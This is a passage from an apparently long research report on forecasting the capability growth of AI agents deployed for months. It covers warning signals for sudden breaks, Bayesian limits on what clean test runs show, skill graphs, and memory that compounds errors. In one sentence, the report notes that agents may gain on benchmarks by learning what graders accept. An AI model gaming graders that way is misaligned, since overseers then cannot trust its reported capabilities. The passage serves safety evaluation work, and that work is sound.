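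*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports a much longer warning for grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to handle new ones correctly. A measure of the network's internal structure gave an average warning of about 12,000 steps, roughly half the training budget. But the warning is counted from the first step where the forecast came within 20% of the right answer, which nobody could have recognised at the time. The measure explains about half the variation in the time remaining before grokking. The fit used only runs in which grokking occurred, so it can't show how often the signal would raise a false alarm.

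Warning systems also tend to work best on the kinds of system they were trained on. *Neural models for prediction of spatially patterned phase transitions* (2025) describes networks trained to recognise approaching transitions in simulated systems. Their warnings were useful far in advance on familiar kinds of system, but on unfamiliar ones they did no better than the baseline more than about 200 time steps before the transition. Howe found a similar weakness in grokking, where a forecaster that had been good at avoiding false alarms no longer gave advance warning once the training procedure changed. A developer watching for the first dangerous break in a new kind of agent would be working with an unfamiliar system.

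### From training data to an agent's experience

The main result of the addition experiment also applies to agents because it is about curve fitting, whatever the horizontal axis measures. If an agent's trend breaks sharply in month three, a curve with the break and a curve without it will fit the scores from the first three days equally well.

Caballero and colleagues also fitted the broken law to quantities closer to an agent's memory, including the size of a text collection a model could search and the computation an agent could use during a test. So breaks don't seem to be limited to changes in a model's weights. The comparison to an agent's memory is loose, because researchers enlarged the collection with ready-made text, while an agent writes its own notes and can write bad ones.

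The figures of 415 and 720 come from one small network learning addition, and the 84% comes from one circuit, so they don't carry over to agents. The experiments also had far more data than an agent developer is likely to get. Each point on the addition curve averages more than 1,000 separately trained networks. An agent developer may have only three runs, and an agent's score at hour 50 of a run depends on what it did in the previous 49 hours.

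Breaks could easily be sharper in agents' capability curves than in training curves, because training changes a network's weights in many small steps, while an agent can save a working program in a single edit. Averaging over several runs could hide such a jump, just as averaging over tasks can.

Signals based on the weights would be useless here because the weights are frozen, but an agent's files are much easier to read than a network's circuits. A half-finished hacking tool in the skill library might well be a precursor of a break. To rely on it, a developer would need to know how long the warning lasts and how often agents write such files without ever gaining the capability. Finding out would require the same kind of comparison that Howe did.

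Some breaks have causes outside the agent. A customer may connect a new database, or the provider may replace the model, and earlier scores could not reveal either change in advance. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) similarly warns that in training, a change in the data can change the curve itself. It also recommends checking for a trend in the residuals, the gaps between the scores and the fitted curve, before using a forecast. If the last five scores all lie above the curve, the slope may already have changed. This check takes little effort, but it can only detect a break that has already begun.

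### What a clean run shows

A 72-hour run without a break is weak evidence that breaks are rare. Suppose an agent's trend breaks once a month on average, at random times. The chance of seeing no break in 72 hours is then $e^{-72/730}$, or about 91%, but the chance of getting from there to the end of month six without one is only about 0.3%.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) worked through the same problem for software reliability in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asking how much confidence a period without failures justifies. The following calculation replaces failures with breaks in the curve.

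Suppose breaks arrive at a constant but unknown rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of none in $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Before the test, the developer has no idea what $\lambda$ is and treats every value from zero upwards as equally likely, which is a uniform prior. After $t$ clean hours, Bayes' rule makes each value's probability density proportional to $e^{-\lambda t}$. Scaling this so that the total probability is 1 gives the density $t e^{-\lambda t}$. The chance of no break in the next $s$ hours is the average of $e^{-\lambda s}$ over that distribution:

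$$P = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda s}\, t e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac{t}{t+s}$$

After 72 clean hours, the next 72 have an even chance of being clean too. The chance of reaching the end of month six, hour 4,380, without a break is $72/4{,}380$, or about 1.6%, which is 1 divided by the extrapolation ratio of about 61. For a 95% chance of no break, the developer could look ahead less than four hours.

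The 1.6% depends heavily on the uniform prior, which gives a lot of weight to high rates. Littlewood and Strigini therefore also give a general version, in which the prior is a gamma distribution with density proportional to $\lambda^{a-1}e^{-b\lambda}$:

$$P = \left(\frac{b+t}{b+t+s}\right)^{a}$$

Setting $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ gives the uniform prior. With $a = 1$, $b$ works like the number of clean hours the developer had seen before the test. The last row of the table instead uses a mixed prior, with a 50% chance that breaks are impossible.

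| Belief before the 72-hour test | Chance of no break up to month six |
|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 1.6% |
| Jeffreys prior ($a = 0.5$, $b = 0$), which favours low rates | 13% |
| Equivalent to 1,000 clean hours | 20% |
| Equivalent to 10,000 clean hours | 70% |
| Equivalent to 81,780 clean hours | 95% |
| 50% that breaks are impossible, otherwise one per 72 hours expected | 68% |

The answer can be almost anything, depending on what the developer believed beforehand. In that row, the test adds less than a hundredth of a percentage point, so the developer can end up at 95% only by starting there. Littlewood and Strigini found the same in software reliability. An engineer who concludes after 1,000 hours of testing that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing must essentially have believed it already.

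The 1.6% is the probability that the fitted trend still holds, for someone who knows only that one run had no breaks. The remaining 98% is not the chance of disaster, because many breaks are small or make the agent less capable.

### Many short runs or a few long ones

Testing many copies at once collects more hours. If the rate is constant and the same for every copy, the chance that all the runs are clean depends only on their total length, so that total can replace $t$ in the formula. If the runs total 38,000 clean hours, about as many as all the agents in *EdgeBench* worked, the chance that a new six-month (4,380-hour) deployment has no break is $38{,}000/(38{,}000+4{,}380)$, or about 90%. The clean record is hypothetical because *EdgeBench* did not test for breaks across different jobs.

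Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, makes the same kind of calculation for aircraft and other critical systems. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, testing one copy until its first failure would take about 1.1 million years on average, far longer than the 38,000 hours above. With 10,000 copies running together, it would still take 114 years.

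However, pooling assumes a constant rate. That is fairly natural for a fixed program, whose faults are present from the start, but much harder to defend for an agent whose memory and skills keep changing. Suppose an agent adds one skill per hour and its growth speeds up sharply once it has 500 skills to combine. Every continuous deployment would reach this break after about three weeks, but even a million hours of 12-hour tests would provide no evidence about it.

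Assuming instead that the rate of breaks rises in proportion to the time since a run started is milder and has nearly the same effect. The chance that a run of length $L$ has no break is then $e^{-\kappa L^2/2}$, where $\kappa$ sets how fast the rate rises. With a uniform prior on $\kappa$, the same derivation gives a formula with squared hours in place of hours, so long runs get much more weight. The table shows the chance that a new six-month deployment has no break after three test programmes of similar total length, none of which had a break.

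| Test programme | Constant rate | Rate rises with time |
|---|---|---|
| 3,167 runs of 12 hours | 90% | 2% |
| 528 runs of 72 hours | 90% | 12% |
| 9 runs of six months | 90% | 90% |

The answer is the same in both columns for the nine long runs because they cover the whole period the claim is about. They also take six months to complete, and many developers would have replaced the model by then.

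The pooled runs must resemble the deployment in other ways too. Littlewood and Strigini stress that test inputs have to be statistically representative of real use, and that engineers have no good measure of how similar two software products are. Hours from an older model, or from coding tasks alone, may therefore count for much less than the same number of hours of representative use. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) adds that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, which shifts the doubt to whether the test set-up and its judgements of success can be trusted. If thousands of parallel agents are scored by the same faulty program, it could miss failures in all of them.

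Butler and Finelli also considered failure rates that change over time. Engineers would then have to estimate the rate separately for each point in a mission, by putting the system into a state it could be in at that point and testing it from there. For an agent at month four, that state includes four months of accumulated notes and tools. A developer who has run the agent for only 72 hours would have to construct a realistic substitute.

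## Can one new skill unlock others and speed up growth?

An agent's growth could speed up late in a deployment if the skills it has stored make further skills easier to learn. For example, an agent that has written a program for reading a company's accounts database can start learning to find billing errors, which it couldn't attempt before. In theory, one skill can unlock another in this way with or without growth speeding up. Agents in recent tests show little sign that learning one skill speeds up learning the next.

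### Skills as a graph

A prerequisite graph has a node for each skill and an arrow from one skill to another if mastering the first makes the second reachable. Some skills need only one of several prerequisites. For example, an agent can fetch a file through either a web browser or a programming interface. Other skills need all of their prerequisites, as when an agent must be able to both fetch a file and read its format to analyse it. Growth tends to take off more abruptly when skills need several others at once.

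*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents such graphs for tasks in law, healthcare, finance, mathematics and office work. The researchers used a language model to judge whether practice on one task would help with another, then used those judgements to order 100 tasks in each field, with the easier ones first. Human reviewers agreed with 89% of a sample of 400 judgements. In these sequences, 69.5% of the eligible tasks needed at least one core skill that had come up before. But on average, earlier tasks covered only 35.5% of the core skills a task needed, so most were new even in a curriculum designed for transfer.

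Unlocking can also show up in a learning curve. Novikov recounts an 1899 study in which Bryan and Harter measured how people learned telegraphic code. The learners' performance sometimes stopped improving for a while as they moved from recognising letters to words, and later phrases.

### Ten skills at once

A score can rise suddenly even when no skill has unlocked another. Suppose a task needs ten skills, each of which works independently with probability $p$. The task then succeeds with probability $p^{10}$.

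| Reliability of each skill | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising all ten skills from 50% to 51% adds only 0.02 percentage points to the task's success rate, while raising them from 90% to 91% adds about 4. The task therefore seems impossible for a long time and then suddenly becomes feasible, even though every skill improved gradually and none helped with any other.

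Now suppose that nine of the skills already work 90% of the time, but the tenth is impossible until the agent writes a particular tool. Writing the tool really does unlock the task, raising its success rate from zero to 35% if the new skill also works 90% of the time. A developer who recorded only the result of the whole task might not be able to tell the two cases apart. Testing each skill separately would show the difference, because one skill would go from 0% to 90% while the others stayed the same.

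Researchers have argued over the same distinction in large language models. Wei and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), collected tasks on which smaller models scored near chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how the tasks were scored. A long sum counts as wrong if a single digit is wrong, so its score behaves like the table above. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the arithmetic curves became much smoother. Novikov agrees and adds that any right-or-wrong scale can turn a steadily slowing curve into an S-shaped one.

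There is also evidence that some jumps are real. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's general error in predicting text fell below a threshold, even with continuous scores. In Howe's small networks, the ability to copy sequences appeared only after a simpler circuit had formed. The two sides' results are compatible because scoring explains some jumps but not others, so researchers have to check each task separately.

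A sudden jump in measured capability can matter for safety even when the scoring method causes it. A break-in that needs ten steps either works or fails, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. An attacker can often try again, too. If the break-in needs ten skills that are each 70% reliable, one attempt succeeds 2.8% of the time, but 25 independent attempts have a 51% chance of at least one success. The lesson from Schaeffer and colleagues is to measure the separate steps as well as the whole task, because gradual progress on the steps can give an early warning.

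### From a graph to a smooth curve

The network of small pieces of credit behind the log-sigmoid in *EdgeBench* is a prerequisite graph. The full derivation goes like this:

1. Divide a task into small units of credit, such as tests passed or lemmas proved. Unit $i$ carries a share $\mu_i$ of the attainable score, and once the agent has unlocked a unit, it stays unlocked. The share of the score unlocked so far is $y$.
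2. Let $K_{ij}$ be how much an unlocked unit $j$ helps the agent unlock unit $i$. The chance that a locked unit opens next is proportional to the total help it gets from all the unlocked ones.
3. Let $r$ be the level of difficulty the agent has reached. The expected growth in the score is then

$$\frac{dy}{dr} = \eta \sum_{i\,\text{locked}}\;\sum_{j\,\text{unlocked}} \mu_i K_{ij}$$

where $\eta$ converts help into progress. Only links from unlocked units to locked ones count.

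4. Assume that the help is spread evenly enough for the double sum to depend only on how much of the score is unlocked. The sum is then proportional to $y(1-y)$, so $dy/dr = \gamma y(1-y)$ for some constant $\gamma$.
5. Assume that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching needed, so that reaching difficulty $r$ takes effort proportional to $e^{hr}$. An agent that searches at a steady rate has then reached a difficulty of about $(\ln t)/h$ after time $t$.
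6. Combining the last two steps gives

$$\frac{dy}{d\ln t} = \beta\,y(1-y), \qquad \beta = \frac{\gamma}{h}$$

whose solution is the log-sigmoid.

The S-shape depends largely on the fourth step. Suppose a task has 100 equal units and every unit helps every other equally. With 10 units unlocked, there are $10 \times 90 = 900$ useful links from unlocked units to locked ones. With 50 unlocked there are 2,500, and with 90 there are 900 again, so growth is fastest in the middle. If the units instead form a chain in which each one helps only the next, there is one useful link until the end. Progress per step of difficulty is then constant, and the S-shape disappears. ByteDance Seed acknowledge this, and expect bottlenecks and prerequisite chains to produce long plateaus, late take-offs or several S-curves in a row.

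### Unlocking without acceleration

In this theory, unlocked units help unlock others, but growth per hour doesn't necessarily speed up. Dividing the final equation by $t$ gives

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = \frac{\beta\,y(1-y)}{t}$$

If $\beta$ is 1 or less, growth per hour falls from the start. The fitted values for all five models in *EdgeBench* lie between 0.44 and 0.93, so all five curves slow down over time. Unlocking makes new credit easier to reach, but not by enough to make up for the remaining credit getting harder to find. Growth speeds up at first only if $\beta$ is above 1; with $\beta = 2$, for example, it would speed up until the agent had covered a quarter of the rise.

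Since $\beta = \gamma/h$, an agent could get there by finding skills that help more with other skills, which raises $\gamma$, or by making the search grow more slowly with difficulty, which lowers $h$. If the agent instead had a tool from the start that only made every search ten times faster, it would reach each score in a tenth of the time, but the curve would keep the same shape.

The theory also assumes that the agent searches at a steady rate. This assumption could fail if the agent keeps building better search tools or gets more copies of itself to share the work. If its search effort doubled every week, the logarithm of that effort would grow linearly with time. The score would then follow an S-curve in ordinary time, with a long stretch of accelerating growth. A curve fitted to the first three days, when the search rate had hardly changed, would miss much of that acceleration.

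Adding up the help from separate units also doesn't represent skills that need several prerequisites at once. As a simple alternative, suppose each unit needs three particular units to be unlocked first. If a share $y$ of units is unlocked roughly at random, the chance that all three are available is $y^3$, so growth is proportional to $y^3(1-y)$. Growth per step of difficulty then increases about 69-fold between $y = 10\%$ and $y = 50\%$, compared with 2.8-fold in the original theory. An agent with many half-finished combinations of skills could therefore appear to improve slowly for a long time before its growth speeds up.

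### If the set of skills keeps growing

The curve levels off because of the factor $1-y$, which is the share of credit still locked. That share can reach zero only if the total credit is fixed, so the theory assumes a ceiling. A ceiling makes sense for one task over 12 hours, but over six months of open-ended work, an agent may get new tools, data and kinds of assignment, and each may unlock skills that weren't in the original graph.

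A small change to the equation shows what the assumption does. Let $U$ be the number of skills the agent has unlocked and $N$ the number it could currently reach, including those it already has. Then

$$\frac{dU}{d\ln t} = \beta\,U\left(1-\frac{U}{N}\right)$$

With $N$ fixed, this is the log-sigmoid. Suppose instead that every new skill brings one more within reach, so that $N$ is always twice $U$. The bracket then stays at one half, and the solution is $U \propto t^{\beta/2}$, a power law that never levels off.

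If $\beta$ is 0.5 and the agent has, by hour 72, unlocked half of the skills it can reach, it is gaining skills at the same rate at that hour whether the set of reachable skills is fixed or growing. By the end of month six, it has about 1.8 times as many skills as at hour 72 if the set is fixed, and about 2.8 times as many if the set is growing. A score on a fixed benchmark still can't pass 100, but the fitted ceilings in *EdgeBench* range from 34 to 63, so a growing set of skills could push a score well past its fitted ceiling.

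In *The Dynamics of Correlated Novelties* (2014), Tria, Loreto and colleagues modelled how a set of possibilities grows. They built on the "adjacent possible", which is everything one step away from what already exists. In their model, someone draws a ball from an urn of different-coloured balls and puts it back with $\rho$ extra balls of the same colour, which makes that colour more common. If nobody has drawn that colour before, they also add $\nu + 1$ balls in entirely new colours, so each discovery makes more discoveries possible.

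If $\nu$ is smaller than $\rho$, the number of different colours drawn after $n$ draws grows roughly as $n^{\nu/\rho}$. With $\nu = 1$ and $\rho = 2$, for example, finding twice as many colours takes about four times as many draws. If $\nu$ is larger than $\rho$, the number eventually grows in proportion to $n$. New colours keep appearing in both cases, but the rate of discovery doesn't keep accelerating, because each draw can produce at most one new colour. An expanding set of skills is therefore a good reason to doubt a ceiling, but a weaker reason to expect faster growth. The model doesn't account for the possibility that one skill matters far more for safety than the others.

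Steady progress can produce a sudden change in percolation models, which describe how separate clusters in a network join up as links are added. In a very large random network, the largest cluster contains a negligible share of the nodes when they average fewer than one link each, but 18% of them at an average of 1.1 links and 58% at 1.5. An agent that steadily learned to use its skills together could pass a similar threshold, after which most of its skills could be combined, either directly or through other skills.

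Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues applied this idea in *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) to transformers trained on an artificial language about objects and their properties. Performance on narrower tasks suddenly started to improve after the networks had learned the grammar and which properties go with which objects. A percolation model predicted how the point where improvement began moved when the researchers changed the structure of the data. This is evidence for thresholds in training a network, but nobody has shown that an agent's saved files behave the same way.

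### When learning speed depends on what has been learned

Novikov's model of experience leads to a similar S-curve without the logarithm. Suppose an agent may meet any of $K$ equally common types of situation, and $L$ is the share it has mastered. The expected gain from one more task is

$$\Delta L = \frac{1}{K}\,g(L)\,(1-L)$$

where $g(L)$ is the chance of mastering a new situation when it comes up. If that chance is constant, the curve slows down from the start. If it grows in proportion to $L$, because every mastered situation helps with the next, the curve is logistic in the number of tasks and speeds up until the agent has mastered half of the situations.

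For example, with 100 types of situation and $g(L) = L$, an agent that starts at 5% needs about 75 tasks to reach 10%. A straight line through those two points would predict about 25% after 294 tasks, but the agent would be at 50%. A formula in which growth can only slow down would usually predict even less. This kind of error makes a safety claim fail, because the first 75 tasks look like slow, steady improvement.

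Novikov assumes the function $g$ rather than deriving it from how skills combine. The same equation gives an exponential, a logistic or a power law depending on which $g$ is chosen. To know which case applies to an agent, a developer would have to measure whether new skills become easier to learn as old ones accumulate.

### Can agents write skills that help them?

Voyager, a Minecraft agent that Wang, Xie and colleagues built with GPT-4 in 2023, was an early demonstration of skills unlocking other skills. It saved working programs, combined them into longer ones, and reached some milestones up to 15.3 times as fast as earlier agents. But the game's designers had already laid out the prerequisites, from wooden tools to stone, iron and diamond, whereas an agent in an office has to work out which skills are worth learning and what they lead to.

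One skill can unlock others only if the agent first writes something useful. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested written skills on 87 tasks, from scientific analysis to software work. Each skill was a folder with instructions and sometimes code or reference material. Skills written by people raised the average pass rate across 18 combinations of model and agent software from 33.9% to 50.5%. On the seven cybersecurity tasks, the rate rose from 29.5% to 48.4%.

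Agents did worse when they used skills they had written themselves. Li and colleagues asked three agents to write skills before each task and then use only those. The agents scored 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Some never opened the skills they had written, some put effort into writing skills that could have gone into the task, and some followed confidently worded but wrong instructions. The size of the effect is uncertain, because *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports an average loss of only 1.3 points from an earlier version of the benchmark, but neither version showed a benefit.

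That test provides little evidence about learning from experience, because the agents wrote the skills before they had any. In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) let an agent try a task, study what went wrong, revise the skill and test it again. They ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on 83 tasks from *SkillsBench*.

| Source of the skills | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| No skills | 45.5% |
| Written by the model before the task | 42.9% |
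| Written by people | 56.4% |
| Revised after trials, with the original revision instructions | 55.9% |
| Revised after trials, with improved revision instructions | 60.7% |

So a model can write better skills than people do if it gets enough feedback. The last row is the closest thing here to a skill that improves the learning of other skills. The agent's instructions for revising skills were themselves a skill, and the agent improved them by following the same procedure. It did this on a few tasks and then used the improved instructions for all 83.

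The improved instructions added 4.8 points overall, with gains of more than 20 points in mathematics and media production and losses in several other fields. On the cybersecurity tasks, the pass rate was 51.4% with the final skills, the same as with no skills, and 68.6% with human-written skills. There were only seven of those tasks, but the result suggests that a general gain may not carry over to the capability a safety claim is about.

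One round of improvement doesn't show compounding, because compounding requires each round to make the next one more productive. Another experiment in the study points towards diminishing returns. On a subset of tasks where revision was known to help a lot, the pass rate rose from 47.5% with one revised version to 82.5% with up to eight, or about 12 points for each doubling of the number of versions allowed. Tao and colleagues also note that their method needs automatic checks of whether a task succeeded, and many customers' tasks have none.

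An agent can get skills from people without learning anything itself. Li and colleagues counted about two million skills in public collections. A customer who installs a good one could raise an agent's ability in an afternoon, and researchers could not foresee that gain from an accumulation run in which the agent relied only on its own notes.

### Does experience make the next skill easier?

*ContinualSkillBench* tests whether a skill library helps agents more than simply remembering earlier work. In the main comparison, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 did tasks in law, finance and healthcare, scored from 0 to 1. They averaged 0.469 when they started each task from scratch, 0.585 when they kept earlier context and feedback, and 0.582 when they also had a skill library.

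Experience clearly helped, but the library made no difference on average. Agents with the library usually did better on tasks that needed an exact answer and worse on open-ended work. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) similarly found that learned skills helped most on tasks with a clear workflow to repeat and sometimes hurt performance on open-ended ones.

Some of the benefit of experience may also have come from learning what the graders accepted. On healthcare tasks with exact answers, GPT-5.3-Codex went from 32% to 86% correct once it could see earlier feedback, with or without a skill library. Much of a gain like that could come from learning the expected form of an answer, which wouldn't unlock any skills outside the benchmark. Averages over 100 tasks also can't show whether the benefit appears early and then stays fixed or keeps growing.

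The *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) contains 120 professional tasks, each with five levels, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. In one task, the agent lists the bug fixes that affect a company's computer chip. At later levels, it must use that list to diagnose a fault, adapt the fixes, review the chip's security and write a notice for customers. The agents kept what they had stored as they moved through the tasks.

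The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks. It could revise its work once at each level after getting feedback. Levels it never reached counted as failures, so the overall figures don't show how well it did on the levels it attempted. The table separates the overall results from those on attempted levels, and compares them with a hypothetical agent that has a constant 75% chance of passing any level it reaches.

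| Level | Tasks in which Opus 5 reached it | Tasks in which it passed | Pass rate when reached | Expected passes at a constant 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 103 | 86% | 90 |
| 2 | 103 | 68 | 66% | 68 |
| 3 | 68 | 47 | 69% | 51 |
| 4 | 47 | 40 | 85% | 38 |
| 5 | 40 | 28 | 70% | 28 |

The hypothetical agent would pass about 46% of all levels and finish 24% of the tasks without learning anything from one level to the next, so the headline results give no evidence of compounding. They don't rule it out either, because later levels have longer checklists and learning may have offset the extra difficulty. The tasks in which an agent reaches level 4 are also probably easier.

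The scoring complicates things further because an agent must satisfy every checklist item to pass a level, and levels average 26.9 items. If items were independent, an agent that got each one right 95% of the time would pass about 25% of levels of that length, and one at 99% would pass about 76%. Grading errors also accumulate across items. The automatic grader agreed with human labels on 96.86% of individual items, so if its errors were independent, it would match the human labels on every item of an average level only about 42% of the time. Many of those errors wouldn't change whether a submission passes, because one with several real faults fails anyway.

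A better test would compare an agent with a copy whose memory resets to its starting state before each task. The *Continual Learning Exam* proposes this comparison because its two main trials differ in feedback and the chance to revise, and neither isolates what the agent carried over from earlier tasks. The benchmark also lets an agent start partway up a ladder with the necessary files supplied. Comparing that agent with one that had worked through the earlier levels would help separate what the second agent had learned from the documents it had produced.

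To test for compounding directly, a developer could record how many attempts or tokens an agent needs to learn each new skill, using skills of similar difficulty. If that number keeps falling as the skill library grows, growth may speed up, and a curve that can only slow down is a poor choice. The agents that wrote their own chess engines made large gains, but mostly by repairing one tool rather than by learning a series of skills that each made the next easier to learn.

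### Why stronger models could behave differently

A more capable model doesn't always gain more from experience. Across all five fields in *ContinualSkillBench*, Opus 4.7 had the best average score without experience but gained the least from it. GPT-5.3-Codex gained the most, and the much older GPT-4o fell in between. GPT-4o saved more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often. Guan and colleagues interpret this as a weakness in turning separate experiences into general procedures. If they are right, a model that does this well could gain much more from the same number of tasks.

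The surrounding software matters too. Six models in the *Continual Learning Exam* ran in two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. All six did better in Hermes-Agent, where they passed 28.2% of levels on average, compared with 16.8% in OpenClaw. Prompting and tool handling, as well as memory, could explain some of that gap.

Small gains in reliability could also have large effects once skills depend on each other. If an agent combines ten saved programs that each work 90% of the time, the combination works about a third of the time and is a poor foundation for further skills. If each program works 99% of the time, the combination works nine times out of ten, and the agent can use it as a part of something larger. Ten such combinations in a row would still succeed only 37% of the time, so the agent would have to test and repair each combination before building on it.

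None of these benchmarks tested Claude Fable 5 or Opus 5.5, which had some of the largest gains in the game experiments, so the lack of clear compounding in the benchmarks is weak evidence about those two models. A developer who plans to deploy one of them for months would need to run the comparison with that model and their own software.

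## Can growth stall or reverse in a long deployment?

Stored experience can also make an agent worse. GPT-5.6 Sol got worse at NetHack, and a late tool error undid much of Opus 5's progress in Go. In a long deployment, an agent may pick the wrong skill from a crowded library, copy an old mistake, rely on a fact that has changed, or lose a detail when it condenses its notes. After many of these failures, the useful material is still in the agent's files, and a repair or a better model could make it usable again.

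### When a growing library hides the right skill

An agent usually chooses a skill from a list of names and short descriptions. Xiaoxiao Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, tested how the length of this list affects accuracy. Two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, read a task and a full list of 5 to 200 artificial skills, such as "Calculate Sum", then named the one skill that matched the task. They chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but about 20% of the time with 200.

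Li fitted this formula to the results:

$$A(N) = \frac{\alpha}{1+(N/\kappa)^{\gamma}}$$

Here $A$ is the accuracy with $N$ skills, $\alpha$ is the accuracy in a very small library, $\kappa$ is the library size at which accuracy has halved, and $\gamma$ sets how steeply accuracy falls. The curve is the log-sigmoid upside down, with library size in place of time. For GPT-4o-mini, $\kappa$ is about 92 and $\gamma$ is 1.72.

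| Skills in the library | Fitted accuracy | Size × accuracy | Accuracy from finding the right kind, then guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 18 | 83% |
| 50 | 72% | 36 | 61% |
| 100 | 45% | 45 | 39% |
| 200 | 20% | 40 | 20% |

The third column estimates how many skills the agent can find when it needs them. That number is slightly lower at 200 skills than at 100. Because $\gamma$ is above 1, the product must eventually fall, and here it peaks at about 110 skills. An agent that added one skill an hour would still be improving at the end of a 72-hour test and would start to decline two days later.

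The last column suggests a reason for the drop. The full library has 40 kinds of skill, with five versions of each. If a model always found the right kind and then guessed among the available versions, its accuracy would fall as the library grew, much like the fitted curve, and would be 20% with all 200 skills. This doesn't prove that the models were guessing, but another of Li's experiments also points to similar skills as the problem. With 20 clearly different skills, both models were always right. When ten of the 20 were lookalikes of the other ten, such as an averaging skill next to a summing skill, accuracy fell by 18 to 30 points.

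Having the model choose a group of skills first, and then a skill within it, recovered much of the loss. In libraries of 60 to 120 skills, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45% to about 84%, and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%. Some "wrong" choices in that experiment were near-synonyms of the right one, such as "Compute Total" for "Calculate Sum", and might have worked equally well. Li measured only the choice of skill, not how many tasks would have failed as a result.

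*SKILL-USE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, August 2026) reported a different pattern with newer models and real skills from public collections. Agents running in Claude Code had libraries of 1, 10, 20 or 30 skills, always including the right one. Performance dropped when the library grew to ten skills, especially for weaker models, and then changed little. In the larger libraries, the agents' usual mistake was to open no skill at all, and they rarely opened a wrong one.

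The two studies' results are easier to reconcile than they first appear. The 2024 models had to name a skill, while the newer agents could ignore the library and work without it. Han and colleagues also filled their libraries with randomly chosen skills, few of which would be close lookalikes, and stopped at 30 skills, a size at which the older models were still fairly accurate. Neither study tested a current model on a library of several hundred real skills, which an agent could plausibly accumulate in six months.

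Opening the right skill can lead an agent to complete less of a task if it follows the skill badly. Han and colleagues took 779 runs in which an agent opened the right skill and compared each with a run of the same model on the same task with no skill library. Agents that followed the procedure closely completed more of the task than they did without the library, while those that followed it only partly completed less, perhaps because they committed to an unfamiliar method and then didn't finish it.

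A library can also stop helping because nobody removes the skills that fail. Zhang, Cui and colleagues studied this in *Library Drift* over 100 rounds of work on difficult Python problems. When the library grew without limits or upkeep, the agent's performance stagnated. They then had the software retire skills with poor results, limit how many were active, and guide the writing of new ones. Success on held-out problems rose from a baseline of 25.8% to an average of 58.4% in the later rounds. Retiring skills too early lowered success by about two points. A developer who measured only the library without upkeep would have concluded that this agent had stopped learning.

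### Errors that copy themselves

When an agent finds a past task that resembles the current one, it tends to produce a similar answer, even if the old answer was wrong. If it then saves the new answer, it has two bad examples to copy in later tasks.

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in three agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks in network traffic. Each started with 100 or 180 examples and worked through 1,200 to about 2,400 tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks they got right under different rules for what to store.

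| What the agent stored | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the starting examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Attempts that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Attempts that passed a check against the true answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| As above, but deleting examples that later proved unhelpful | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

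Agents that stored every attempt did worse than agents that stored nothing new, although the difference was tiny for network attacks. To test whether copied errors were responsible, Xiong and colleagues corrected the mistakes in the examples the driving agent retrieved. Its performance improved at once, and where the agent stored every attempt, the gap between the corrected and uncorrected versions widened during the run, which is good evidence that the errors were compounding.

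The strict check stands in for a careful human reviewer, and few customers would review every task. A language model was a less reliable reviewer. Automatic cleaning can also cause decline as well as fix it. When the model also decided which old examples to delete, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, apparently because it deleted useful ones.

Errors can also persist after someone deletes the note that caused them. Suppose an agent saves the rule "always pick the cheapest item" and follows it for a week. If someone then deletes the rule but keeps the records of that week's purchases, the agent may write the same rule again when it next looks through its records for lessons.

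Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They tested agents on household tasks in a text-based world, online shopping and simple science experiments. They ran each of three models through ten rounds of learning and, after every round, tested the agents on held-out tasks with their memory frozen. At the end, agents that stored plain records of past attempts succeeded on 53.5% of tasks on average, compared with 49.0% for agents that stored rules and summaries and 49.3% for agents that stored these alongside the records. The best design, which scored 59.9%, kept only the records and results, wrote new advice for a task when that seemed useful, and discarded the advice afterward.

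Despite the paper's title, all four designs beat a basic agent with no memory, which averaged 40.6%. The harm was concentrated in one model, Llama 4 Scout. When it stored both records and rules, its performance declined in the later rounds, and it finished at 7.2% on the science tasks, compared with 9.4% without memory. On the household tasks, it succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded its advice and 26.7% when it saved the advice. The same change made a difference of only about three points for Qwen3-Coder-Next, a stronger model on these tasks. Wang and colleagues found that earlier faulty rules were associated with later ones, which fits their explanation but doesn't establish that the earlier rules caused the later ones.

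### Old facts and shrinking summaries

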